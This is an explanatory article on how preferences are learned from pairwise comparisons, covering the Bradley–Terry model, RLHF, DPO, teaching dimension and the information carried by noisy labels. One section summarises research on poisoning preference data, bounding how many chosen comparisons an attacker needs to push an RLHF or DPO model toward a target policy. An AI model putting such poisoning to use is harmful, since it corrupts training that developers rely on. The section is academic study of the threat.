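# What makes a feedback source an effective teacher of preferences

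## How preferences are taught through comparisons

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, infers what someone wants from the choices they make. Most commonly, a person looks at two options, such as two film recommendations or two chatbot answers, and marks the better one. From many of these comparisons, the learner works out a rule that also covers options nobody has compared. Psychologists were studying such judgments in the 1920s. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now use them to shape how those models answer.

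Comparisons are popular because people find them easy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human judgments, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more readily than consistent scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The drawback is that each comparison carries at most one bit of information. Some feedback sources teach far more per comparison than others, and not always because they make fewer mistakes.

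### Reward functions and the Bradley–Terry model

Learners usually assume that the choices reflect a reward function, which gives every option a numerical score, higher for better ones. The simplest reward functions weight an option's attributes, such as price, length or politeness, and add them up. With language models, a neural network takes in the whole answer and outputs a score, without anyone having to list the attributes.

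People do not always pick the option they would score higher, so the learner also needs an account of how scores turn into choices. The standard account is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength, and an option's chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a reward r, multiplied by a constant β, the formula becomes

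P(option 1 preferred to option 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

When two options have equal rewards, the teacher has a 50% chance of choosing either one. With β = 1, the teacher has a 73% chance of choosing an option with a one-point advantage and a 95% chance of choosing one with a three-point advantage. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every option doesn't change them, and no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of a reward.

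The constant β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the labeler picks at random, and as β grows, the chance of picking the worse option approaches zero. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula by assuming that people settle for choices that are good enough on average. Of all the patterns of choice with that average quality, the formula describes the one that adds the fewest assumptions. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so textbook versions often leave β out and treat it as part of the scale of the rewards.

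The learner fits the model by adjusting the rewards to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each pair adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual label. The penalty is about 0.05 if that probability was 95% and about 3 if it was 5%, so confident mistakes have the most influence on what is learned.

Real labelers often don't behave this way, but the fitting procedure returns an answer regardless. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what that answer is. The Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for example, whoever builds the dataset draws the winning responses from one pool and the losing responses independently from another. When it does not fit, the learner ends up with the Bradley–Terry model closest to the labeler's actual choice frequencies,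 with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. A labeler who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will therefore still get a set of scores, but those scores will depend on which pairs the labeler happened to see.

### From labels to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's judgments, then uses it to train a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which answer in each pair was preferred. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy,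 writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the penalized problem, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales. A policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward, which is the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become since training began, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The developer can then put the remaining difference into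 the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The β in DPO sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β that describes the labeler's rationality. DPO and the method with a separate reward model use the same model of choice, so both inherit any errors in how it describes the labeler.

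### Who picks the pair, who labels it, and what the learner assumes

Christiano and colleagues separated three jobs that people who write about feedback tend to assign to "the labeler" alone: choosing pairs, labeling them, and interpreting the labels. An algorithm trained three reward predictors, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and sent out the ones on which the predictors disagreed most. Contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task watched clips of one or two seconds and labeled each pair, typically within five seconds. The learner interpreted the labels with a Bradley–Terry model, modified to include a 10% chance that the human answers at random. This change accounts for the mistakes people make even when the difference is glaring, which the plain formula does not allow for.

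Other pipelines divide the work differently. In InstructGPT, the pairs were whatever the model had produced, and the reward model's loss did not account for random labeling errors. Some recent datasets don't need anyone to judge individual pairs. Lambert describes how the developers of two openly released models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took preferred responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. The choice of those two models determined both the pairs and the labels, so "feedback source" describes the whole arrangement better than "labeler".

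What makes a feedback source a good teacher depends on what it is used for. The obvious standard is accuracy, or how often its labels agree with the target preference. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) uses this standard. It estimates a separate β between −1 and 1 for each crowdworker alongside the rewards, and a worker who tends to pick the worse option gets a negative value.

A rival theory holds that effective teaching depends mainly on which comparisons the learner sees. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) argues that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some reward functions indistinguishable, and that the remedy is to choose other environments and queries.

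The remaining theory concerns whether the learner interprets the labeler's behavior correctly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says that standard practice treats β as a single fixed measure of noise, and proposes altering it so that comparisons count for more when they are likely to reflect the true reward more faithfully. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives an example of misinterpretation, in which a robot infers the reward poorly because it wrongly assumes that its human demonstrator is rational.

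The 2017 experiments already suggest that accuracy cannot be the whole story. Christiano and colleagues compared their contractors with a synthetic labeler that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the simulated robots human labels were usually somewhere between half as efficient and equally efficient, which is what the accuracy theory predicts. But on one robot, Ant, the humans taught better than the error-free labeler, apparently because their instructions asked them to favor clips in which the robot stood upright, and standing turned out to be a useful step toward the goal. (The human result is a single run, so it should not bear too much weight.)

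In Pong, when the experimenters collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The labels were synthetic and contained no errors, so the problem was that the comparisons covered only the program's early play.

### A labeler who weighs two attributes

A small example makes it possible to put numbers on these effects. Every option has a score a on attribute A and a score b on attribute B. For chatbot answers these might be thoroughness and brevity. The labeler's utility is

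U = θa + (1 − θ)b

where θ is the weight on A. It takes one of sixteen values, 1/32, 3/32, 5/32 and so on up to 31/32, and the learner starts with no reason to favor any of them. To learn the preference is to find θ.

Suppose one option gains Δa on A and loses Δb on B against its rival. Its advantage in utility is θΔa − (1 − θ)Δb, which is positive exactly when

θ > Δb / (Δa + Δb)

So each comparison tests one threshold. If the option gains three points on A and loses one on B, the threshold is 1/4, and a labeler who prefers it rules out 1/32, 3/32, 5/32 and 7/32. If the labeler makes no errors, only the threshold matters, so a gain of thirty and a loss of ten would be an equivalent test.

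The size of the stakes also affects how accurate a Bradley–Terry labeler is. The advantage can also be written as (Δa + Δb) times the distance between θ and the threshold, so the labels become erratic when the stakes are small or θ is close to the threshold. With θ = 21/32, β = 1 and a threshold of 1/2, a labeler picks the better option 58% of the time when one point is at stake on each attribute and 96% of the time when ten points are. Accuracy therefore depends on the pair being compared as well as on the labeler.

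Now take a pair in which one option is better on both attributes. There is no threshold to test, because every θ favors the same option. An error-free labeler gets the pair right every time, and all sixteen values survive. A dataset made up entirely of such pairs would score 100% for accuracy and would leave the learner exactly where it started. (The learner in this example already knows that more of A and more of B are good things. One that did not could pick up that much.)

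### Two ways to measure what a comparison teaches

One measure of a comparison's informativeness is how much it shrinks the feasible region, the set of preferences consistent with every label so far. Learning theorists call this set the version space. When the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, a comparison splits the space of possible weights and rules out one side. Jeon and colleagues describe this as cutting the space in half, though the two parts need not be equal. In the example, a pair with threshold 1/2 leaves eight values of θ whichever label it gets, while a pair with threshold 1/16 leaves either one or fifteen. The measure is easy to use but brittle, because a single wrong label permanently eliminates the true θ.

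Mutual information copes with errors. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give it as

information = H(label) − average of H(label | reward function)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has zero. H(label) is the learner's current uncertainty about which option the labeler will pick. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the target. It comes from the labeler's own noise and is averaged over the reward functions the learner still considers possible.

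Identifying one of sixteen equally likely values takes four bits of information. An error-free answer at threshold 1/2 provides one bit. At threshold 1/16, it provides 0.34 bits on average, because it identifies the value one time in sixteen and otherwise rules out only one value. The pair in which one option is better on both attributes provides no information. If the labeler flips one label in ten at random, an answer at threshold 1/2 provides only 0.53 bits.

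The subtraction matters when the two options are identical. The learner cannot predict which one the labeler will mark, so H(label) is at its maximum, but knowing θ would not help, so the two terms cancel. A learner that chose only the questions whose answers were hardest to predict would keep asking about pairs like this, where the label is random.

### Passive learning, active learning and teaching

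Even when every label is correct, the choice of examples can greatly change how many a learner needs. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. In passive learning, the examples arrive at random, and the learner needs on the order of 1,000 of them because it has to wait for some to fall close to the threshold on both sides. In active learning, the learner chooses each question, so it can ask about the midpoint of the remaining interval, halve the interval each time, and finish in about 10 questions. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the threshold can teach it to any precision with two examples, one just below it and one just above.

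Learning the two-attribute labeler's preferences is the same kind of problem. A passive learner receives random pairs, many of which test thresholds that earlier labels have settled. An active learner starts with a pair whose threshold is 1/2, then keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining range. A teacher who knows θ can immediately choose the pairs whose thresholds lie on either side of it.

Active learning is less reliable outside such simple cases. Christiano and colleagues called their disagreement rule a crude approximation to the value of a question, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

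A preference usually has to be taught because the teacher cannot just write it down. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can sort rocks reliably but cannot place the dividing line in a student's head, and so teaches by picking out good specimens. Someone who always recognizes the better answer may likewise be unable to state a value for θ.

An honest teacher must label every example truthfully, while other teachers may attach any label. An honest teacher can therefore help the learner only by choosing which examples to show. A teacher who can construct any example has more choice than one who must draw from an existing pool, such as pairs of answers that a language model has already produced. The teacher also has to know how the learner draws its conclusions, since a set of examples that identifies the target for one learning algorithm may mislead another.

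By this standard, most people who label data for language models are not teachers. A contractor who ranks answers may know the target preference but doesn't choose which answers to compare.

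## Teaching dimension: the fewest comparisons that identify a preference

A teacher who knows the target preference and picks every comparison provides a benchmark for all other feedback sources. If correct labels from another source identify the target, the teacher could have shown the learner the same labeled comparisons, so the teacher never needs more. Around 1990, learning theorists began counting how many labels such a teacher needs.

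### Teaching sets

The theory starts from a class of possible targets, such as the sixteen values of θ in the two-attribute example or all the ways to rank ten films. The learner knows the class but not which member is the target. A teaching set for a target is a set of correctly labeled examples that rules out every other member of the class. Some targets take more examples than others, and the teaching dimension of the class is the number for the hardest one:

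TD(class) = maximum over targets of (size of the target's smallest teaching set)

Goldman and Kearns (*On the Complexity of Teaching*, 1992) and Shinohara and Miyano (*Teachability in Computational Learning*, 1990) arrived at this idea independently. Goldman and Kearns wanted to exclude collusion, in which the teacher and the learner agree on a code beforehand, for instance that a pair with threshold 5/16 stands for the fifth value of θ, whatever its label. A teaching set therefore has to work for every consistent learner, meaning one whose answer agrees with all the labels it has seen.

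### Teaching one weight

Suppose the two-attribute labeler has θ = 21/32 and makes no errors. Fifteen thresholds, from 1/16 to 15/16, separate neighboring values of θ. The teacher first shows a pair with threshold 5/8, and the label rules out the ten values below 5/8. A pair with threshold 11/16 then rules out the five values above 11/16, which leaves only 21/32. Every interior value needs two comparisons, because a single comparison eliminates values on only one side. The two extreme values, 1/32 and 31/32, need one comparison each. No value needs more than two, so the teaching dimension of the class is 2.

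A learner that chooses its own questions by binary search needs four. It tests 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and then 11/16. The last two are the teacher's pairs, and they make the first two redundant, but the learner had no way of finding them sooner. Goldman and Kearns point out that any list of questions that identifies the target is itself a teaching set, so it cannot be shorter than the smallest teaching set.

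If the thresholds are drawn at random, the learner has to wait for both decisive ones. Each draw has a 2 in 15 chance of being one of them, so the first takes 7.5 draws on average. The other then has a 1 in 15 chance per draw and takes another 15 on average, for a total of 22.5. If no threshold is repeated, the average falls to about 10.7.

Two yes-or-no labels can pick out one value in sixteen, which takes four bits, because the teacher knows the answer and can choose comparisons whose labels the learner considers unlikely. Someone who asks without knowing the answer gains at most one bit per comparison on average. Six of the sixteen values lie above 5/8, so the first label had a 6/16 chance and supplies log₂(16/6), or 1.4 bits. Only one of those six lies below 11/16, so the second label had a 1/6 chance and supplies the other 2.6 bits.

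### Teaching a ranking

To teach a ranking of n items, a teacher needs the n − 1 pairs of neighbors: first against second, second against third, and so on. These pairs are sufficient because the rest follow by transitivity. Each is also necessary. If the teacher leaves out the pair in fourth and fifth place, for example, the learner cannot rule out the ranking with those two items swapped. Every other item is above both or below both, so the swap changes no other pair's order, and the swapped ranking agrees with every label the learner has seen. The same argument applies to any other pair of neighbors.

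For ten items, the teacher shows only the nine pairs of neighbors in the ranking, out of 45 possible pairs. A learner that picks its own pairs starts with 10!, or 3,628,800, possible rankings. In the worst case, each answer eliminates at most half of those that remain, so it needs at least 22 comparisons. A learner given random pairs needs to see all nine pairs of neighbors, which takes an average of 45 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9), or about 127, draws. Even if no pair repeats, it needs an average of about 41 of the 45 pairs to be sure of the ranking.

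The gaps grow with the size of the problem, as the following counts for error-free labels show. (The random averages for weights are for interior values.)

| Target | Teacher chooses | Learner chooses, worst case | Random pairs, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 weights | 2 | 4 | 22.5 |
| One of 1,024 weights | 2 | 10 | about 1,535 |
| Ranking of 10 items | 9 | at least 22 | about 127 |
| Ranking of 100 items | 99 | at least 525 | about 25,600 |

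When InstructGPT's contractors ranked nine answers, eight of the resulting 36 pairs determined the other 28. Those 28 pairs add no information about the order, though they still affect how a Bradley–Terry model spaces out the scores.

How much a teacher helps depends on whether one counts labels or wrong predictions. *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders* (Goldman, Rivest and Schapire, 1993), which gives the result for neighboring pairs, counts wrong predictions. In its example, a gambler bets on every game of a tournament among n teams in which the higher-ranked team always wins. If a helpful organizer schedules the games between neighbors first, the gambler loses at most n − 1 bets. But a gambler who chooses the order of the games can do just as well by adding one team at a time and betting that it is worse than each team already ranked, starting from the top. The first lost bet shows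 where the new team ranks, so the gambler loses at most one bet per new team. A teacher can therefore greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but not the maximum number of mistakes a learner makes when choosing the order itself.

In both examples the teaching set consists of close calls. Goldman and Kearns find the same pattern for checklists. Suppose a labeler accepts an answer only if it meets three particular criteria out of a possible twenty. Four examples are enough to teach this rule. An accepted answer that meets only those three shows that the other seventeen are optional. Three rejected answers, each missing just one of the three, show that each is required.

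### VC dimension and the cost of ruling out exceptions

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples. A class shatters a set of examples if, for every way of labeling them, some member of the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The higher it is, the more random examples a learner needs before it can expect to be right about most new ones.

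The class of sixteen weights has VC dimension 1. For a single pair, some weights give one answer and some give the other, but given two different thresholds, no θ lies below the lower one and above the higher one. For rankings of ten items, the VC dimension is 9, the same as the teaching dimension. If nine pairs link the items without forming a loop, some ranking matches any labeling of them. Ten pairs always contain a loop, and no ranking matches labels that all point the same way around it.

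Goldman and Kearns show that the two measures can also be far apart. In a preference version of one of their constructions, a labeler prefers the shorter of two answers on each of 1,000 topics, with at most one exception. If there is an exception, one comparison on that topic identifies the labeler's preferences, but if there is none, the teacher has to show a comparison from every topic, because any topic left out could be the exception. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, the highest possible for a class of 1,001 members. The VC dimension is 1, since no member of the class has two exceptions. A learner that only had to be right about most topics could assume there were no exceptions and be wrong about at most one topic.

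The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose 1,024 labelers cover every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions of taste, and each also has a question to which only that labeler says yes. The VC dimension is 10, but that one extra question identifies the labeler. Whether a teacher can do much better than random examples therefore depends on the target preference. Teaching is quick when a single comparison sets the preference apart, and slow when the preference is a rule without exceptions, because the teacher has to rule out each possible exception.

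Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, consider judging a class by its hardest member often too restrictive. Removing the labeler without exceptions from the class above lowers the teaching dimension from 1,000 to 1. Recursive and non-clashing versions of the measure are less restrictive because they let the learner assume more about how the teacher chooses examples.

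### Finding a smallest teaching set

The smallest teaching set is easy to spot for one weight or a ranking, but finding it in general is a set-cover problem. Each comparison covers the wrong members of the class that its label rules out, and the goal is to cover all the wrong members with the fewest comparisons. In the weight example, the pair at 5/8 covers ten of the fifteen wrong values, and the pair at 11/16 covers the other five. In the ranking example, only the comparison between fourth and fifth place covers the ranking with those two swapped, so every cover has to include it.

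Goldman and Kearns prove that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to set cover. Set cover is NP-hard, and no known algorithm reliably solves large instances in reasonable time. A simple greedy method gives an approximate solution by repeatedly picking the comparison that rules out the most remaining alternatives. Shinohara and Miyano show that the resulting set is at most 1 + log₂(size of the class) times as large as the smallest teaching set. For a class of 1,024 members, it is at most eleven times as large.

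For linear rewards, a teacher only needs to cover certain comparisons. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) studies a learner that imitates a teacher's choices of action using a linear scoring rule. Each choice compares the chosen action with every rejected one. A set of choices teaches the target if and only if it covers the extreme rays, which are the feature differences that no combination of the others can replace. Rankings have a similar structure, because "first beats third" follows from "first beats second" and "second beats third", but a comparison between neighbors can't be inferred from any others. Finding the smallest set of choices is still NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can find a set whose size is within a factor of log(k − 1) of the smallest, where k is the number of available actions. Similar covering arguments apply to teaching a reward function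 across several environments.

A short teaching set can also greatly reduce the computation a learner needs. Shinohara and Miyano construct teaching sets for rules of the form "at least k of these attributes must be present", where the learner knows neither k nor which attributes count. Their sets use at most two examples per attribute. No fast algorithm can recover such rules from random examples unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

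### Learners that settle on one answer

So far the learner has kept every possibility that fits the labels. Any finite set of comparisons leaves such a learner with an interval of possible values for a continuous weight, so its teaching dimension is infinite. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, note that this is odd because practical learning algorithms return a single answer from any dataset. They drop the requirement that a teaching set work for every consistent learner and ask how many examples one particular algorithm needs.

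Suppose the reward is w·x, where x lists an option's attributes and w their weights. Let z be the feature difference of a comparison, the preferred option's attributes minus the rejected option's. The label means that w·z is positive. A maximum-margin learner, such as a support vector machine, picks only the shortest w for which w·z is at least 1 in every comparison. With one comparison, this w points in the same direction as z. A teacher can therefore convey the direction of the target weights with one comparison whose feature difference is parallel to them, regardless of the number of attributes.

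In the two-attribute example, the target weights are 21/32 on A and 11/32 on B. The teacher shows a pair in which one option is 21 points better on A and 11 points better on B. The learner's weights are then in the ratio 21 to 11, so θ = 21/32 exactly.

One option is better on both attributes, so a learner that keeps all consistent values would learn nothing from this pair. The label is just as uninformative for the maximum-margin learner, which learns only from the teacher's choice of pair, combined with its own rule for picking among the weights that fit. If the same pair had been chosen by chance and the labeler's true θ were 3/32, the label would still have been correct and the learner would still have concluded that θ was 21/32.

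A teaching set made for the cautious learner transfers better to the maximum-margin learner than the reverse, though not perfectly. The simplest pairs with thresholds 5/8 and 11/16 trade 3 points of A for 5 of B and 5 points of A for 11 of B. The maximum-margin learner infers θ = 2/3 from these pairs, which is close to 21/32. But its estimate depends on how many points are at stake in each pair, while the estimate of a learner that only tracks thresholds does not.

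Liu and Zhu also cover logistic regression, and their result applies directly to preference learning, because fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry model is logistic regression on feature differences. Their learner pays a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pulls the weights toward zero. The learner stops where the pull of the data balances the pull of the penalty. If a teacher shows the same comparison n times, the two balance at the target w* when

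n × t / (1 + eᵗ) = λ‖w*‖²

where t is the difference in reward between the two options according to the target. The fraction t/(1 + eᵗ) never exceeds about 0.2785, so n must be at least λ‖w*‖²/0.2785. Liu and Zhu prove that mixing different comparisons cannot reduce this number. The fraction peaks at t ≈ 1.28, where the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better option a 78% chance of winning. The most effective comparison is therefore moderately easy. When the gap is much wider, the learner already expects the label and barely adjusts.

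With λ = 1 and β = 1, teaching the weights 21/32 and 11/32 takes two copies of a comparison. With β = 10, the weights are ten times as large, and teaching them takes 198 copies. These copies teach the learner how consistent the labeler is, which is reflected in the length of w. A learner that only has to predict which option wins doesn't need that length, so one comparison is enough at any λ.

A teacher who gives numerical scores can reduce repetition by exaggerating them. Zhu and colleagues describe ridge regression, which fits a line to scores under the same kind of penalty. If the true slope is 2 and λ = 0.5, a truthful score of 2 at x = 1 gives the learner a slope of 1.33, while a score of 3 gives exactly 2. A preference label records only which option is better, so the teacher can't exaggerate it and has to repeat it instead.

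### Teaching a policy through RLHF or DPO

Developers of language models usually care more about the trained policy than about the reward. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on how many chosen comparisons it takes to make a learner adopt a given policy. They study malicious data, but an attacker who picks data to produce a particular policy is solving a teaching problem.

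They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponential of another weighted sum. For an RLHF learner with no other preference data, they show that at most

λ‖w*‖² / 0.2785

comparisons are enough, rounded up. Here w* is a set of reward weights for which the target policy is the best response to the penalized training problem. This is Liu and Zhu's formula again, because the reward-learning step is again logistic regression.

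For DPO, the number is roughly

λ(D − tolerance)² / 0.2785

where D is the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the reference policy, from which training starts. The tolerance is how far from the target the learner may end up. Nika and colleagues prove bounds of this form from above and from below, though for different settings of the tolerance. A policy twice as far from the starting point takes about four times as many comparisons.

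They conclude that the further the target is from the reference policy, the more comparisons DPO needs relative to RLHF. Their formulas support a weaker claim. When the reward and the policy use the same features, and each response counts as a single action, the reward weights that produce the target policy have length βD, where D is the target's distance from the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. The RLHF bound then grows with the square of the distance, as DPO's does. For the same λ and a small tolerance, DPO needs about 1/β² times the RLHF bound at any distance. That factor is 100 when β = 0.1, and it comes from how the two learners scale their penalties.

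The number of comparisons needed changes if the learner already has preference data. If those data alone lead to the target policy, the teacher doesn't need to add any comparisons. Otherwise the new comparisons have to outweigh the old ones, and the upper bounds on how many are needed grow with the size of the existing dataset.

### What the teacher has to know

These counts are low because they assume a teacher who already knows the target preference, which most developers who collect preferences don't. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) considers a developer with a limited labeling budget who has to choose which pairs to label for DPO before seeing any of the answers, and who tries to pick the pairs that will most improve the final policy. This is an experiment design problem, and the teaching dimension only gives a lower limit on how many labels it takes to identify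 the target exactly.

A teacher sometimes needs to know the settings of the learner's algorithm as well as which algorithm it is. Zhu and colleagues observe that a teacher who is unsure of the penalty λ in ridge regression cannot teach an exact weight with any finite set of examples. They suggest that the teacher give the learner a few examples, ask it to predict the output for a new one, and use the answer to estimate λ.

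A teacher is also limited by which comparisons are available. If the only pairs in the two-attribute example have thresholds of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, a teacher can narrow θ = 21/32 down no further than four values, 17/32, 19/32, 21/32 and 23/32, however many labels it gives. Nika and colleagues assume the opposite extreme, that for any response the teacher can find another that differs from it by whatever combination of features is needed for teaching. This is a strong assumption for real text, since changing one feature of an answer tends to change others.

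Finally, the labels have to be correct, and the most informative pairs can be the ones people are most likely to mislabel. A Bradley–Terry labeler with θ = 21/32 and β = 1 would correctly label the pair that trades 3 points of A for 5 of B 56% of the time, and the pair that trades 5 for 11 62% of the time. The labeler would get both right, and so teach the correct value with two comparisons, 35% of the time.

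## What labeling errors cost and what they reveal

A learner that allows for labeling mistakes never rules out any preference. Each label makes some preferences more likely and others less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the labeler is right.

### How many bits an unreliable label carries

Take a labeler who errs at random on one comparison in four, however easy or hard the pair. If a comparison splits the learner's remaining possibilities evenly, a label with accuracy q carries

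1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. At 75% accuracy this comes to 0.189 bits, and an uneven split yields less. At 60% it is only 0.029 bits. A labeler who improves from 75% to 90% teaches nearly three times as much per label.

A learner can identify θ from four one-bit answers if the labeler makes no errors. With the labeler who is right 75% of the time, the learner needs at least 21 answers to be nearly certain of θ, even if every question is ideal.

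The usual remedy is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, a vote of three such labelers is right 84% of the time and a vote of five 90% of the time. This improvement is slow when each question depends on earlier answers. Binary search for θ takes four questions and fails if any answer is wrong, so it succeeds 32% of the time with one label per question and 65% of the time with five. Reaching 95% takes 17 labels per question, or 68 in all.

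Voting also discards information, because the result doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous. A majority of three carries 0.375 bits, and recording the vote count raises this to 0.446 bits. Three labels on three different pairs that split evenly carry up to 0.566 bits. A learner that can handle noisy labels therefore often does better with labels on new pairs than with repeat labels on the same pairs.

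Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that doesn't require repeating comparisons. They compare every response in a set with every other response once, and score each by the share of comparisons it wins. Lucky wins and unlucky losses tend to cancel out. In their model, the most a policy can gain from M comparisons grows roughly with the square root of log M, and Bradley–Terry noise changes the constant but not the form of the law.

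### Errors that repetition does not remove

Voting helps only if labelers are right more often than not on the pair in question and do not all make the same mistake. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

Shared mistakes are harder to notice than random ones. Suppose attribute A is thoroughness, B is brevity, and θ = 21/32. Every labeler skims the answers and so notices only half of any difference in thoroughness. These labelers behave as if θ were about 0.49. They mislabel pairs with thresholds of 1/2, 9/16 and 5/8 but get the other twelve of the fifteen thresholds right, so they are 80% accurate. They also always agree with one another. A learner that trusts them will settle on 15/32, and further labels will only make it more confident in that value. The labeler with random errors is only 75% accurate but eventually teaches the right value.

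### The Fisher information of a comparison

Real labelers are seldom equally accurate on every pair. A Bradley–Terry labeler errs more often when the two options are close in value. Fisher information, which measures how precisely one observation locates an unknown quantity near its true value, accounts for this variation. It adds up over independent labels, and no unbiased estimate can have a variance below the inverse of the total.

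Let w be the reward weights, with β absorbed into them, and let z be the feature difference, here the first option's attributes minus the second's. The labeler picks the first option with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·z)). Write y = 1 if that happens and y = 0 if not. The logarithm of the probability of the label is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

When w changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p)z, so the slope of this expression is (y − p)z. Fisher information is the average of the slope's outer product with itself, meaning the table of products of every pair of its entries. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), which gives

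Fisher information = p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the labeler is equally likely to pick either option, and it approaches zero as the choice becomes obvious. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare an obvious choice to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The factor zzᵀ grows with the square of the feature difference z. When two options are identical, z is zero, so coin-flip labels between them provide no information.

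In the two-attribute example, the information about θ is p(1 − p)(Δa + Δb)². The figures below are for a labeler with θ = 21/32 and β = 1, and pairs with 20 points at stake in total. The last column gives the approximate number of labels needed to reduce the standard error of the estimate to 1/32, half the gap between neighboring values.

| Threshold of the pair | Accuracy | Information about θ | Labels needed |
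|---|---|---|---|
| 5/8 | 65% | 90.8 | 11 |
| 1/2 | 96% | 16.1 | 64 |
| 3/8 | 99.6% | 1.4 | 715 |
| 1/4 | 99.97% | 0.12 | 8,650 |

With the same labeler, a company that used only pairs with a threshold of 1/4 could advertise nearly perfect labels, but it would need almost 800 times as many labels as a company that used the threshold of 5/8.

Accuracy and information can increase together. At a threshold of 1/2, raising the total stakes from 2 points to 20 makes the labels more accurate and raises their information from about 1 to 16. Accuracy and information conflict when the feature difference stays the same size and the pair becomes easier to label for some other reason.

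Shen and colleagues tested whether both factors matter in practice. They trained reward models on answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the labeler. One rule selected pairs whose outcome was close to 50–50, and another selected pairs with varied feature differences. A third, D-optimal design, combined both criteria by maximizing the determinant of the total Fisher information. It outperformed the other rules and gave more stable results.

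### What errors reveal about the strength of a preference

Errors also carry information. Ask an error-free labeler about one pair with a threshold of 1/2 a thousand times, and the same answer comes back a thousand times. The learner finds out only that θ is above 1/2. A Bradley–Terry labeler with 20 points at stake picks the better option about 96% of the time, and that frequency discloses the size of the advantage:

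β × advantage = log(p / (1 − p))

Here the result is 3.1, and dividing it by 20 puts θ about 0.156 above the threshold, which is 21/32. In this respect, a noisy chooser can be more informative than a rational one.

The quantity on the right is the log odds, measured in logits. A labeler who picks the better option 73% of the time reveals a gap of about 1 logit. Wide gaps are hard to measure this way. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 0.2 logits when the true frequency is 73%, but about 1 logit when it is 99%, because the labeler is then likely to make only one or two errors.

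The learner has to know β to convert logits into utility. If β is unknown but constant, the learner can work out both β and θ from two pairs with different thresholds. If β varies from pair to pair, the learner cannot use the frequencies alone to tell a small difference from a large one that people fail to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Votes would split between two equally good summaries, but they might also split between a sound summary and a fluent one with a serious error that few readers check for.

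When β varies, the Fisher information about the gap is β²p(1 − p), so even a 50–50 split gives little information about the gap if β is small. Suppose two options are one point apart and a learner must identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's bound, it needs at least 4 labels if β = 1 and at least 325 if β = 0.1.

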